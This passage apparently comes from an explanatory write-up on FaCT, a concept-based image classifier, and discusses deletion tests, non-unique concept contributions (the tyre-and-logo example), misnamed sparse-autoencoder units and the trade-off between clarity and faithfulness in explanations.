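Inserting the SAE lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points, and the volunteers still rated the concepts well. When the researchers deleted concepts in order of their contributions, the score fell faster than when they ranked concepts by other measures, including Sobol indices. This suggests that the contributions are a better guide to importance. However, this is another deletion test, so Kumar and Ahuja's objection applies to it.

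Contributions that add up exactly to the score may not be the right ones, because the weights depend on the concepts. Suppose a score is the product of the activations for "tyre" and "logo", 2 × 3 = 6. We could credit "tyre" with all 6, by treating the "logo" activation of 3 as its weight, and "logo" with nothing. We could also credit each with 3. Both splits add up to 6, but removing either concept would reduce the score to zero. The design of a B-cos network selects one such split, but the exact sum doesn't show that it is the best one.

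Even an exact contribution is calculated for an SAE unit, so the explanation can still be wrong if people have misnamed the unit. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also found a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. Deleting them sharply reduced accuracy, so the network depends on them, but they can't explain why it chose one category over another.

Some conflict between clarity and faithfulness is unavoidable when a few concepts have to summarise a model that computes with many more, but the results for NMF and HU-MCD suggest that a better method could still improve both. FaCT's predictions draw on 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with up to 32 active at each position in the image. A reader who sees only the few largest contributions is still seeing a summary, although FaCT can show how much of the score the summary leaves out. FaCT explains only its own predictions, so anyone already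 using an ordinary classifier would have to replace it with FaCT to get these explanations.
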